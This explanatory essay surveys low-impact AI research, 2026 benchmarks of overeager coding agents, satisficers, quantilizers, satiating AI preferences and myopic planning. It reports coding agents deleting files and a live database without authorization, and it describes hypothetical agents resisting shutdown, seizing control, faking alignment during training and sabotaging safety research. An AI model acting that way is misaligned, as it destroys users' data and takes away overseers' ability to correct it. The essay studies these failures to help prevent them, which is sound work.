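Side effects began to appear in the crate world when the weight, μ, was too small. With μ above 1, the agent never reached the goal square in any world. Reaching the square ends the run, after which the agent can't achieve any auxiliary goal, so the scaled penalty is exactly 1. Under the formula, finishing is then worth 1 − μ, which is negative.

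These worlds are tiny. Relative reachability is especially hard to scale because it compares every pair of states, and a world with a million states has a trillion pairs. Attainable utility needs only one estimate per auxiliary goal, and Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied it to larger worlds in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). They would accept wasted motion, such as pacing the factory floor, but not the destruction of things the real task might need.

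The same year, Krakovna and colleagues took a different approach in *Avoiding side effects by considering future tasks*, rewarding the agent for remaining able to do other tasks later in the same place. They proved that, with a suitable baseline and no randomness in the world, this reward gives the agent no reason to interfere with other processes. In gridworlds, it avoided side effects better than penalizing irreversible actions. To prevent bad offsetting, they kept rewarding the agent for as long as the finished task stayed finished, but Lindner and colleagues point out that this gives the agent a reason to avoid being switched off. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues still considered the choice of baseline, distance and weight unsolved.

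### Low scores on impact, large harms

The failures look worse in an agent more capable than any in a gridworld. Arbital's article on low impact considers an AI that must cure cancer while changing as little else as possible. In the baseline, cancer patients die. An AI that counts deaths as part of the state of the world could cure the patients and then make sure that the same number of people die anyway, which is the same failure as in the rescued vase example.

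An obvious repair, exempting everything that follows from completing the task, exempts too much. If an AI paints a car pink with self-copying machines, the spread of those machines also follows from painting the car. It is acceptable for people to notice the new colour but not for the machines to spread. A rule that separates the two by calling one good and the other bad brings back the long list of values that low impact was meant to replace. A neutral rule discussed in the article would allow only the consequences that most ways of doing the task share. That rule doesn't suit a task like shutting down a nuclear power station, because the owners want less radiation released than is typical.

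Low impact can also reward an agent for keeping the world from changing. If the baseline is what would have happened without the AI, then people's reactions to the AI's work count towards its impact. An AI might therefore alter its programmers so that they do what they would have done anyway, or spread through the galaxy to keep everything else on its expected course. It might also take control of the weather so that its later actions can't disturb it. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* traces both offsetting and this kind of interference to the baseline, though a suitable distance measure can reduce them. A crate in the corner results from a poor distance measure instead, and no choice of baseline will fix it.

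Chaotic systems such as the weather cause a different problem, because the smallest disturbance eventually changes everything in them. Every plan, however cautious, leads to different storms next year. If all plans have the same enormous impact, the penalty no longer affects which one the agent chooses. An agent with a crude model of the world could pass every test, then lose its restraint once it understood that every act changes the weather.

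Armstrong and Levinstein respond by measuring probabilities instead of outcomes. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, who chooses a candidate partly because there were apricots instead of biscuits, and that vote decides the election. The breakfast changes the outcome, but nobody could have predicted in which direction, so the probabilities barely change and the impact is low. This is a sensible answer to chaos, but an AI that counts only predictable harm might release a poison as long as it couldn't tell who would be hurt. Lindner and colleagues knew of no working system that used the idea.

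Like the AI told to paint one car pink, a low-impact agent may also work extremely hard to bring its impact down. After filling the cauldron, the broom can still reduce its impact by mopping up every drip and then drying the air. Unlikely disasters give it endless work. A one-in-a-trillion chance of an outcome at a distance of 10¹⁵ adds 1,000 to the expected distance, which at Mickey's price costs 10 points, ten times the value of the job. The broom would then spend its time making that chance smaller still. This counts against a penalty with no maximum, which is what Armstrong and Levinstein asked for, although their distance based on the largest difference in probability can't exceed 1. (A search that doesn't press for the very lowest impact would put less strain on a flawed measure.)

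### Setting the weight and getting work done

A designer might look for the right μ by starting with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lowering it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that this could fail suddenly. A million small reductions might change nothing, and the next might take the AI straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. There may be no safe setting in between, because people will report and discuss anything noticeable the AI does, and this could affect economic policy and the future of AI. An AI that foresees this would count it as impact, so it might have to choose between doing nothing and having a large effect.

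Their solution is to exempt a specific result that people want. Suppose Earth needs to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. A single low-impact AI would refuse to help, since saving the Earth is a very large change. So the designers build two AIs, one to supply the horizontal coordinate and one to supply the vertical. Each cares only about the case where the other is off. In that case the laser misses because it lacks the other coordinate, so giving the correct number has almost no effect. Both AIs therefore give correct numbers, and the laser hits the asteroid. The arrangement fails if the AIs are robots that can see each other working. It also depends on two agents having a large effect together while each counts its own effect as small, which can happen when nobody wants it, for instance with a backup agent.

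Even with a good weight μ, an AI can choose the wrong plan if the distance measures only the size of a change. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. It might choose a process that produces a small amount of poison over one that produces a larger amount of oxygen. No value of μ corrects this, because the distance must also account for which changes matter.

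### Learning which changes matter

In the comments on Arbital's article about low impact, Christiano again argued that an AI should learn low impact by predicting people's judgments, without a definition of impact. He also answered the objection that "big change" is simple to learn and "important change" is not. If an agent can recognize big changes, and 1% of them are important, it can predict that any given big change has a 1% chance of being important. A reasonable learner will do at least as well as this, so learning should be at least as safe as building in a measure of size and using it to avoid or flag changes. Christiano added that learning fitted existing systems and had a better record than hand-written definitions, and that low impact seemed unlikely to have a clean definition.

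Yudkowsky replied that people can check only so much. He imagined ten checkers who can each do 4 careful checks and 40 quick ones a day, or 440 in all. If the AI ranks the catastrophic act as only the 1,000th most worrying, nobody will look at it. If 1% of big changes are important, as Christiano supposed, an AI that proposes 10,000 big changes a day will include about 100 important ones. Checkers who can't tell which those are would find four or five of them on average.

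Yudkowsky also worried that an agent trained on labelled examples might learn a peculiar version of "important" that matches people's judgments until the agent gains new abilities, and then fails in some strange case. If researchers understood the central idea of low impact, they could check whether the agent had learned it. He doubted that builders of a limited AI would want to make it so intelligent that they could take all this learning for granted.

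Christiano makes the stronger case about what can be built, since years of work on explicit measures had produced good results in small worlds but left a list of problems unsolved. Yudkowsky's objection still stands, because being right on average gives little protection against a rare disaster. The two positions overlap. Arbital's article suggests using an impact measure to rank the changes that people should review, and Lindner and colleagues propose treating a high penalty as a signal to ask the designer for feedback. A rough measure is enough for this purpose, as long as it doesn't rate a disaster as low-impact.

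### Coding agents that do more than asked

Today's coding agents are closer to Christiano's proposal than to a formula, because they mostly learn from examples and feedback. In 2026 several research groups tested how well these agents avoid changing things they weren't asked to change.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who casually asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, and another looks like an old leftover but holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents shown in the example deleted it.

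Changing even a tiny file can do harm that isn't obvious from the size of the change. Qu and colleagues define an overeager action as one that the user didn't authorize, explicitly or implicitly, and that either changes something or reads something sensitive. Reading a private key without permission counts even though it changes nothing, while erasing a huge test database at the user's request doesn't count. An agent's impact therefore doesn't show whether it exceeded its authority. Some actions are both high-impact and unauthorized, as when a coding agent erased the live database of the company PocketOS and its backup in 2026.

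A good impact measure would still penalize some unauthorized actions. For example, deleting the only copy of a password makes every state in which the password exists unreachable. Relative reachability would penalize that deletion, though a measure that counted deleted bytes would barely do so.

Qu and colleagues' main benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. In a separate set of 76 paired scenarios, they tested the effect of removing the request's statement of what the agent may touch. The share of overeager runs rose from 0.0% to 17.1% (13 scenarios) for the Chinese model GLM-4.6 running in Claude Code, and from 3.9% to 15.8% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. The agents apparently relied on being told the limits. But the scenarios were hand-picked, and for GLM-4.6 the effect shrank to 2.6 percentage points when the researchers also randomly varied the wording, files and other features.

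The software around the model mattered more. Across the 500 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source agent that stops to ask before continuing. Stopping to ask didn't seem to leave more work unfinished, as OpenHands completed 74.8% of tasks overall, compared with 69.9% for Claude Code. The exact rates are less certain, because when people rechecked a sample of 50 runs, they agreed with only 76% of the automatic judge's findings of overeagerness. All the false positives came from a single type of scenario.

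In *VERIHARM-BENCH*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for runs that complete the task but also do damage. In one example, a user asks for a script that adds one file's contents to another, without adding them twice if it runs again. The script works as requested, but the agent also empties the original file. Four leading agents completed 95.1% of the 150 tasks on average, but only 37.0% without causing the particular harm the researchers were testing for. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, at 44.7%.

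These aren't everyday rates, because Chen and colleagues had other models rewrite ordinary tasks, up to five times each, until an agent caused harm. They kept 1,046 such cases and chose the 150 that scored highest for quality. People reviewed 25 of the 150 and judged 84% of those to be valid tests. The result shows that cases found with weaker models can also lead stronger ones to cause harm, since none of the four agents had taken part in the search. Each test checks the final state of the files for only one harm, so it would miss any others.

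*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025 on a benchmark of about 7,400 samples. The agents read too few or too many files for their task in up to 98.5% of cases, but this figure does not include changes to files. In up to 59.3% of code-writing cases, they altered text they should have left alone, but for these tasks the measure covers only a function's written description, which is usually easy to restore. Deleting files without permission is more serious, and the worst combination of agent and model did so in 24% of file-management cases.

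Do and colleagues also compared ways to reduce such behaviour. Adding rules to the agent's instructions hardly helped: the average rate of misbehaviour went from 12.8% to 13.0% for the smolagents agent and from 18.2% to 17.0% for OpenHands. Choosing a few relevant rules and narrow tools for each task, such as a tool that can edit only one function, reduced the rates to 6.1% and 12.3%. The improvement was smaller for OpenHands, which still had its ordinary file editor and command line and could use them to get around the new tools.

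## Stopping at a threshold

A low-impact broom may go on mopping and drying because some other plan always has slightly less impact. A broom that accepted "good enough" could stop. The economist Herbert Simon described human choice this way in 1955, and his word for it was satisficing. People don't know all their options, can't work out every consequence and have limited time, so they set a standard, called an aspiration level, and take an option that meets it. Li, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Quantifying Bounded Rationality*, quote his remark that a player needs to look only for a "good" move, not a "best" one. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, give the example of someone who stops looking for an apartment after finding a good enough one.

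Simon was explaining how people cope with their limits. AI safety researchers want to use a threshold for the harder task of holding back a machine that could find a much better plan.

### One name for three designs

An engineer who asks for a satisficing AI could get any of three programs. Let U be the score of an outcome and E the expected value.

- A capped maximizer takes the plan with the largest E[min(U, c)], where c is a ceiling above which the score stops rising.
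- A satisficer accepts any plan with E[U] ≥ s, where s is the threshold.
- A first-adequate search looks at plans one at a time and takes the first with E[U] ≥ s.

Mickey's original broom is a capped maximizer with a ceiling of 1, and it floods the workshop because a 0.9999 chance of a full cauldron scores higher than a 0.999 chance. Turning Simon's idea into a score can cause the same problem. Li and colleagues represent an aspiration level as a score that is 0 up to the level and 1 above it. The expected value of that score is the probability of exceeding the level, so an agent that maximizes it will make that probability as high as it can.

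A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 has no reason to prefer a plan that scores 0.9999 to one that scores 0.999, since both pass. But it still has to pick one of the plans that pass, and the definition of a satisficer doesn't specify how. The least-effort broom was a satisficer that picked whichever passing plan took the least effort.

The first-adequate search is closest to what Simon described. It takes the first adequate plan it finds and doesn't examine the rest, so its safety depends on the order in which it considers plans. A broom that starts with ordinary plans will soon reach "carry twenty buckets" and stop looking, but one that starts with the most forceful plans might divert a river before it considers buckets.

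A program can also follow the satisficer's rule and still behave exactly like a maximizer. An easy way to find out whether any plan reaches 0.95 is to find the best plan and check whether it passes, and the program might then carry out that plan. Arbital warns that an agent's reasoning contains many steps where taking the top-ranked option is as easy as taking a random high-ranked one.

### A gamble on paperclips

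In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong imagines a satisficer that scores one point per paperclip and has a threshold of 9. It meets this threshold once it is 90% sure it has made ten paperclips, because 0.9 × 10 = 9, assuming it has made none if it is wrong. A capped maximizer with a ceiling of 9 has an expected score of only 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 from the same plan, so it counts the paperclips again.

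That makes the satisficer look better, but a commenter on Armstrong's post made it look much worse with a gamble that offers a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips.

| Plan | Expected paperclips | Expected paperclips, capped at 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of ten | 9 | 8.1 |
| 99.9% chance of ten | 9.99 | 8.991 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ | 10 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

The satisficer accepts all three plans, including the gamble, which will almost certainly produce nothing. The capped maximizer treats the gamble as worthless, because paperclips beyond the ninth don't count.

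A designer can avoid both mistakes by capping the score and accepting any plan whose expected capped score reaches a threshold. With a ceiling of 9 and a threshold of 8, the 90% plan passes and the gamble fails. The threshold has to be lower than the ceiling because no uncertain plan could have an expected capped score of 9. Arbital's example of a broom that accepts a 0.95 chance of a full cauldron combines a cap and a threshold in this way.

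Requiring the agent to keep its expected score above the threshold, so that it can't place a bet and walk away, also fails. Armstrong explained in the comments that once the agent reached the threshold, it would blind itself or turn itself off, because its expected score can't fall if it never learns anything new.

### Setting the level

If the threshold is too high, satisficing becomes the same as maximizing, which the threshold was meant to prevent. This happens when the threshold lies between the best option and the second best, because only the best one passes.

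If the threshold is higher than anything the agent can reach, the agent may never settle down. Shinriki and colleagues studied this with a simple learning rule for choosing between slot machines. The rule values each machine at

(share of past plays) × (average payout − aspiration level)

and plays the one with the highest value. Suppose the agent has spent 80% of its plays on a machine that pays 1 point half the time, and 20% on one that pays 1 point 30% of the time. With an aspiration level of 0.4, the machines are worth 0.08 and −0.02, so it stays with the better one. With a level of 0.9, they are worth −0.32 and −0.12, so it goes back to the worse one in case that turns out to be good enough. In simulations where no machine could meet the level, the agent kept exploring, and it lost less when it could adjust the level in the light of what it had seen.

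The danger is greater for an AI that people can switch off. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody turns off the broom before it finishes. Carrying buckets then has at most a 90% chance of filling the cauldron, which falls short of a 95% threshold. Any plan that meets the threshold has to interfere with the switch or the person next to it. With an 85% threshold, the broom could leave both alone.

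### An agent that only has to press a button

Even a well-chosen threshold determines only which plans are acceptable. In 2015 Armstrong argued that this leaves a satisficer's behaviour undefined. His example is an agent with a complicated score based on paperclips and a threshold of 0.5. In one minute it can press a button that makes a single paperclip, enough to meet the threshold.

The agent could wait and then press the button. It could also write a giant piece of Harry Potter fan fiction first, or force people on Reddit to think up creative ways of pressing the button and use the best one. It could send out another agent to turn the universe into cream cheese, or turn itself into a maximizer. Each of these plans meets the threshold as long as the button still gets pressed, however wasteful or destructive the plan is. Armstrong concluded that designers who want a satisficer to do only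 the minimum have to build that in deliberately.

Armstrong's agent could bother with cream cheese even if it gained nothing by it, because it has no competing preference to stop it. A person who does just enough work to keep a job stops there because they also want free time. Giving the agent a dislike of effort would rule out the fan fiction, but it would also make the agent favour destructive plans that happen to be easy.

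A threshold removes an agent's need to go further, but the agent still can. The satisficing broom can stop at twenty buckets, but it could also keep going, because a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also passes a threshold of 0.95.

### Satisficers and power

If nearly all the adequate plans were harmless, an agent that chose among them at random would usually be harmless, even though it would be free to do something terrible. Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli proved a theorem that bears on this in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022).

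Their example uses three playing cards, two in one group and one by itself. The pair could represent the outcomes an agent can still bring about if it stays on, and the single card the outcome if it is switched off. The cards are worth 10, 5 and 0 points, and there are six ways to assign those values. A maximizer takes the card worth 10. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks at random among the cards worth at least 3. The table gives each agent's probability of taking a card from the pair.

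| Value of the pair | Value of the single card | Maximizer | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10, 0 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5, 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5, 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0, 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 5 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The satisficer never favours the single card, and in two of the six orders it always takes from the pair. Its average is the same as the maximizer's. An agent that deliberately picks the worst card also has this average, as does a satisficer with any other threshold that at least one card can meet.

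The general theorem needs two main assumptions. First, the agent must be retargetable, meaning that swapping the values of two outcomes swaps how the agent treats them. Second, of the two sets of outcomes being compared, the larger must contain a counterpart for every outcome in the smaller, plus others. Turner explains in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that an outcome can be a state of the world, a whole history or the receipt of an object. Under these assumptions, of the rearrangements of values that make the agent favour one set over the other, at least half make it favour the larger set. Because power keeps more outcomes within reach, many kinds of agent will tend to keep or gain it.

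The result is weaker than it may sound, because it counts every rearrangement of values equally, whereas developers train an AI towards particular goals. It also assumes that the satisficer chooses at random among adequate outcomes, which rules out one with a built-in preference for ordinary outcomes. Drawing a card at random would give the same two-thirds, so the satisficer isn't seeking power in the usual sense. It often ends up with power because more of the outcomes involve it. The theorem does mean that lowering the threshold won't, by itself, steer an agent away from power, but it doesn't show that satisficers are as dangerous as maximizers.

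### Choosing from trusted plans

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer changes how the agent picks among good plans. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which introduced her work, presents it as a formal version of satisficing. It is also the best-developed proposal for mild optimization. A quantilizer works in four steps:

1. Start with a trusted distribution D, which gives each plan a probability. This might be how likely a person would be to choose it.
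2. Rank the plans by expected score.
3. Keep the highest-ranked plans whose probabilities add up to q, and discard the rest.
4. Draw one of the remaining plans at random, in proportion to D.

When q is 1, the agent imitates the trusted distribution D. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer over the plans that D includes. Unlike an ordinary satisficer, it has no fixed standard of success, so it chooses from the top fraction of plans even on an easy job where an average plan would do.

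The remaining plans have a total probability of q under D, so the quantilizer has to divide their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. (If a plan straddles the cut-off, only part of its probability survives.) If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer chooses plan a, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm that plan a does, measured in any units and never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives

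Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. If a plan drawn from D has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in ten thousand. The risk gets that high only if all the catastrophic plans are in the top 1%. The bound holds even if nobody knows in advance what the catastrophe would be. A maximizer has no such bound, because it can pick a plan that people would almost never choose.

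Taylor also proved that no other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher expected score. The guarantee would fail if a rule gave some plan more than 1/q times its trusted probability and all the harm came from that plan. A quantilizer achieves the best expected score within this limit by giving the highest-scoring plans as much probability as the limit allows.

A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* argues that this theorem is more important than the general idea of staying close to safe behaviour, which developers already use. When they train a language model on human ratings, they often penalize it for moving away from the original model. The penalty uses KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. This average can stay small even when a rare plan becomes much more likely. Suppose training raises a plan's probability from one in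 a million to one in a hundred and scales down all the others proportionally. The KL divergence is only about 0.08. A quantilizer with the same divergence could multiply the plan's probability by no more than about 1.09.

### Where the bound stops helping

The bound is only useful if D is fairly safe and q isn't tiny. If one in a billion human plans would cure a certain disease, a quantilizer would need a q of about one in a billion to choose such a plan reliably. The bound would then multiply a one-in-a-million risk by a billion, which guarantees nothing. Arbital describes a related worry, that a quantilizer may fall short of very good long-run outcomes because they are currently so improbable.

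Another problem comes from good effects that the score leaves out. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides what the designer wants into a stated score and an unstated remainder. Human demonstrations should do reasonably well on the remainder. As *when to use quantilization* puts the case, a teacher may forget to list some failures, but shouldn't leave out mistakes that the teacher often makes. Suppose the demonstrations lose at most k points on the remainder on average, and no plan gains more than c points on it. The quantilizer's true expected score is then at least

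E_Q[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

where E_Q[U] is its expected stated score. With q at 0.01, k at 0 and c at 1, the guarantee is 99 points below the stated score. The reason is that the demonstrations may include some harmful plans whose harm is balanced by the unstated benefits of others. The quantilizer could keep the harmful plans and discard the beneficial ones. If the unstated benefits have no upper limit, the quantilizer has no guarantee at all, though pure imitation still does.

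Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a misleading score. In one, a car had to get out of a valley, but its score measured how far right it was, so a maximizer parked on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish. In another, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and the maximizer leaned until it fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely.

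The quantilizers beat the maximizer on all three tasks. They improved substantially on plain imitation of the human players only with the hopping robot, with q at 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. One of those was pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers learned from a few hundred or a few thousand recorded games, so they only approximated the mathematical rule.

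Repeated decisions can also defeat the bound. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 can multiply the probability of a particular choice by 10, so over ten decisions it can multiply the probability of a particular sequence by ten billion. In one thought experiment, an AI buys or sells a single share every minute. Under the trusted distribution, each choice has a probability of one half, so neither is unusual. But another computer records the trades as ones and zeros, and after a million trades it runs the record as a program. By choosing its trades carefully, the AI could write the code for a hostile AI, even though each trade was at most twice as likely as usual. The 1/q bound still holds for the total harm if the harms from separate decisions simply add up, but it fails when the harm comes from the combination of decisions.

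Despite these limits, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for the idea behind mild optimization, that an agent should optimize an imperfect score only so hard. Unless a flawed score contains an astronomical amount of information, a capable enough maximizer of that score will cause a catastrophe, and it would do better to ignore the score. But if the designers constrain the agent enough, it can use even a modest amount of information to do better than it would by ignoring the score. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law, though a designer would still have to find how hard the agent should optimize.

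### Aiming for a range

An aspiration-based agent deals with Armstrong's problem by choosing among adequate plans in a separate step. In the version described in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), the designer specifies an aspiration set, which is the range of acceptable results. The agent finds ways of acting whose expected total falls within that set, then uses safety and performance criteria to choose among them.

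The set can cover several quantities at once. Mickey might ask for 95 to 100 litres in the cauldron and no more than one litre on the floor. The agent never combines these into a single score, so extra water in the cauldron can't make up for a wet floor. Mickey has to build any trade-off he would accept into the set. A range also has an upper limit, unlike an ordinary threshold, so a plan expected to deliver 10,000 litres fails.

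But the requirement applies to averages. A plan with equal chances of leaving the cauldron empty and pouring in 200 litres has an expected total of 100 litres, which is within Mickey's range. An agent aiming for between 9 and 11 paperclips would accept the paperclip gamble, since its expected result is 10. The later criteria would have to reject such plans, for instance by penalizing a wide spread of results. An aspiration-based agent is better defined than Armstrong's satisficer, but much of its safety still depends on how well somebody writes those criteria.

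### Preferences that are cheap to satisfy

All these designs build in the stopping point from the start. But training may also give an AI wants that its developers never intended, and some of these may be easy to satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, argues that developers should consider satisfying those easy wants. It compares them to hunger. Most people would steal if they had no other way to eat, so a stable society makes sure they can eat without stealing.

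The proposal imagines an AI called Alex that wants a high reward, which is the number used to update a model during training. Suppose experiments showed that Alex wouldn't exchange a guaranteed reward of 1 for anything with more than a 1% chance of a reward of 0. The developers could then give Alex a reward of nearly 1 after every task, unless they caught it undermining their control, and add a small bonus for good work. If Alex cared only that someone had calculated the update, the developers wouldn't have to apply it to the model they were using.

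An example shows why this could help. Suppose Alex would get a reward of 1 for seizing control and 0 if it tried and failed. If it expected only 0.2 from cooperating, it would have a reason to try whenever its chance of success was above 20%. If it expected 0.99, it would need a chance above 99%. That figure would fall to about 89% if Alex were only 90% sure that the developers would keep their promise.

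Finding out what an AI wants may be hard, because it might not believe the offer or might expect developers to disapprove of its answer. In two trials, Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of its own, though in one it reluctantly chose a donation to charity. Redwood also warns that a satisfied AI might work less hard.

The main objection, which Yudkowsky and Soares also made about lazy agents, is that a single open-ended want is enough to keep an agent unsatisfied. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, compares a person's need for oxygen, which is easy to satisfy, with their wish to make the world better, which isn't. Similarly, an agent with the score min(paperclips, 9) + staples has no use for a tenth paperclip but will always want another staple.

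According to the same page, an agent with only modest wants could still remain unsatisfied, because it might never be certain that it had got what it wanted, or might want to protect it forever. An AI that cared only about painting one car red could keep building defences in case somebody tried to paint the car blue. Even an AI that could be satisfied might need a whole solar system first, in which case it would probably start with the Earth.

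In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares call the argument about adding preferences a simplification. Their underlying claim is that "push the world in this direction" is a simpler and more stable basis for planning than "push a little, but not too much". A designer can write down a limited kind of pushing in a few lines, as Taylor's rule shows. Yudkowsky and Soares could still be right about what training tends to produce, though their claim rests on a general lesson from past research.

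Redwood Research accepts much of the objection. If an AI's motives were 90% a wish for reward and 10% a wish for power, Redwood thinks satisfying the first would probably be a mistake, because the AI might then act mainly on the second. But its wish for reward would still give it something to lose. Suppose cooperating were worth 0.9 to the AI, with its wish for reward satisfied, while seizing control would be worth 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. It would try to seize control only if it thought its chance of success was above 90%. If the developers didn't satisfy its wish for reward, cooperating would be worth nothing to it, so any chance of success would be enough.

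This restraint doesn't apply to harm the AI could do without getting caught, such as deliberately poor safety research. It also disappears once the AI is almost sure of winning. Redwood therefore doesn't expect the method to work on the AI systems Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, which are vastly more powerful than humanity. It hopes satisfied AIs that are too weak to take over will honestly help make later ones safe.

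## Short planning horizons

The AI keeps building defences around its red car only because its objective includes later years. An agent whose planning horizon ended this afternoon would paint the car and have no reason to guard it tomorrow.

"Myopia" can refer to at least four designs:

- Short-sighted goal: the agent's score counts only outcomes up to some point, such as the next hour.
- Short planner: the agent looks a fixed number of steps ahead whenever it chooses, but it goes on choosing indefinitely.
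- Short-sighted training: developers adjust the agent after each action using only what follows soon afterwards.
- Divided job: separate instances of an AI each do one stage of a job, and each cares only about how its own stage ends.

Arbital's version of Mickey's broom has a short-sighted goal with a deadline of one o'clock. Its horizon shrinks as the deadline approaches, whereas the horizon of a planner that always looks one hour ahead keeps moving forward, so the planner will still be looking one hour ahead next year.

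In Yudkowsky's list of principles for a limited AI, myopia takes the form of dividing a job into stages. One broom might fetch the water and another pour it, with neither planning past the end of its own stage. This suits only jobs that can be split into stages whose results somebody can describe and check.

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, precisely defines a short-horizon planner. At each step, the agent uses what it has learned to model the next N steps. It finds the actions with the highest total score in that model, takes the first one in the real world, and then repeats the process with a new model. The designer deliberately makes the model inaccurate by ending it after N steps, even though the real world continues.

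### When waiting pays

Suppose an agent can follow one of two plans. Plan X earns 1 point per step. Plan Y earns nothing for five steps while the agent gathers resources, and then earns 10 points per step.

| Horizon (steps) | Plan X | Plan Y |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 |

The agent chooses X with a horizon of 5 and Y with a horizon of 6. With the shorter horizon, it would choose X even if Y gave a million points per step from the sixth step on. Holtman's planner with N set to 5 faces the same choice at every step and always picks X. After 100 steps it has 100 points, while Y would have given it 950.

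Unlike an agent with a sharp cut-off, an agent that discounts will wait for a large enough reward. It counts each step for a fixed fraction of the one before. If that fraction is 60%, the five-step delay multiplies Y's value by 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. Y's ten points per step are then worth about as much as 0.8 of a point per step without the delay, so the agent chooses X. If Y gave 20 points per step, the agent would choose Y.

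Even with the cut-off, a short planner can finish a scheme that it would never have started. If somebody else does the first step of gathering, only four remain, and Y yields 10 points on the fifth step, beating X by 10 to 5. The same thing happens if the agent gets better at gathering and needs only four steps. Its designers would have to shorten the horizon as it improved, much as they would have to raise the penalty on effort for a lazy agent.

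Holtman claims three safety benefits for the short planner. It never works to gain new abilities that would help only after more than N steps, so people have fewer hidden purposes to look for in its actions. Mistakes in how its score rates the far future have no immediate effect on safety. And if people ever had to fight it, they could exploit its failure to plan ahead. The first benefit is the most useful, but it doesn't cover abilities that also help sooner, such as a faster computer that an agent buys to finish today's work and still has tomorrow.

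### Foresight without concern

An agent with a short planning horizon and an agent with a short-sighted goal may make the same choice for different reasons. Suppose a slow leak will rot the workshop floor by spring, and both agents leave it alone. The first doesn't predict the rot, because its model stops long before spring. The second may predict the rot but give it no weight.

Mickey could ask the second broom what will happen to the floor and get a correct answer, but that wouldn't show that the broom cared about the floor or would have mentioned the leak unasked. If someone extended the broom's score to cover next year, it could also start on a long scheme at once, because it already has the forecasts.

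Developers therefore have to measure an agent's horizon by what it gives up now for later results, rather than by testing what it knows about the future.

### Learning one answer at a time

In *Partial Agency*, Abram Demski (2019) argues that some kinds of training favour myopia by default. Taking up an idea of Evan Hubinger's, he considers a neural network that learns by answering questions one after another. Suppose a slightly worse answer to question 1 would make question 2 much easier. Training penalizes the worse answer. It then strengthens whatever parts of the network produced the good answer to question 2, and these needn't be the parts that made the question easier. Other parts can be strengthened without having been penalized, so manipulating later questions in this way tends to die out.

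Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by rewarding its actions, and it usually takes into account how an action affects later rewards. It can therefore reinforce an action that sets up a later reward as well as the action that obtains it. Demski presents this as rough intuition and reports no experiment, but it explains why training on separate examples and training on long tasks could produce different agents.

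Short-sighted training doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent, though. Demski points out that training might produce a network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Such a network could give short-sighted answers throughout training while having a much longer-term goal of its own.

*Open Problems with Myopia*, a 2021 essay by Xu and Hubinger, makes the same distinction between myopic training and myopic cognition, which concerns how the agent thinks. They concede that it is unclear exactly what myopic cognition is. Their standard example of a promising design is an agent that imitates a person and gives no weight to later rewards. They note that this agent would never imitate badly now to make imitation easier later.

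They also hoped that myopia would prevent deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal afterwards. That looks like giving up reward now for reward later, which a myopic agent shouldn't do. But they found several ways deception could still occur.

One general difficulty is how an agent reasons about other instances of itself. Suppose each instance can give up 1 point to hand the next instance 10. An instance that cares only about its own score has no direct reason to do so. But it might reason that all the instances think alike, so if it gives up the point, the one before it will have done the same. Each instance after the first then gains 9 points overall, and together they behave like one far-sighted agent. The same reasoning would undermine dividing a job among several instances as a safeguard.

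### Attempts at a definition

Demski and Hubinger kept looking for a definition that would exclude such cases. One attempt uses a weight, fₙ(i), for how much the agent counts the ith reward when making its nth decision. For a completely myopic agent, fₙ(i) is 1 when i equals n and 0 otherwise. More generally, an agent is myopic if it weights the same rewards differently when making decisions at different times. For example, it may give tomorrow's reward no weight when deciding today but full weight when deciding tomorrow.

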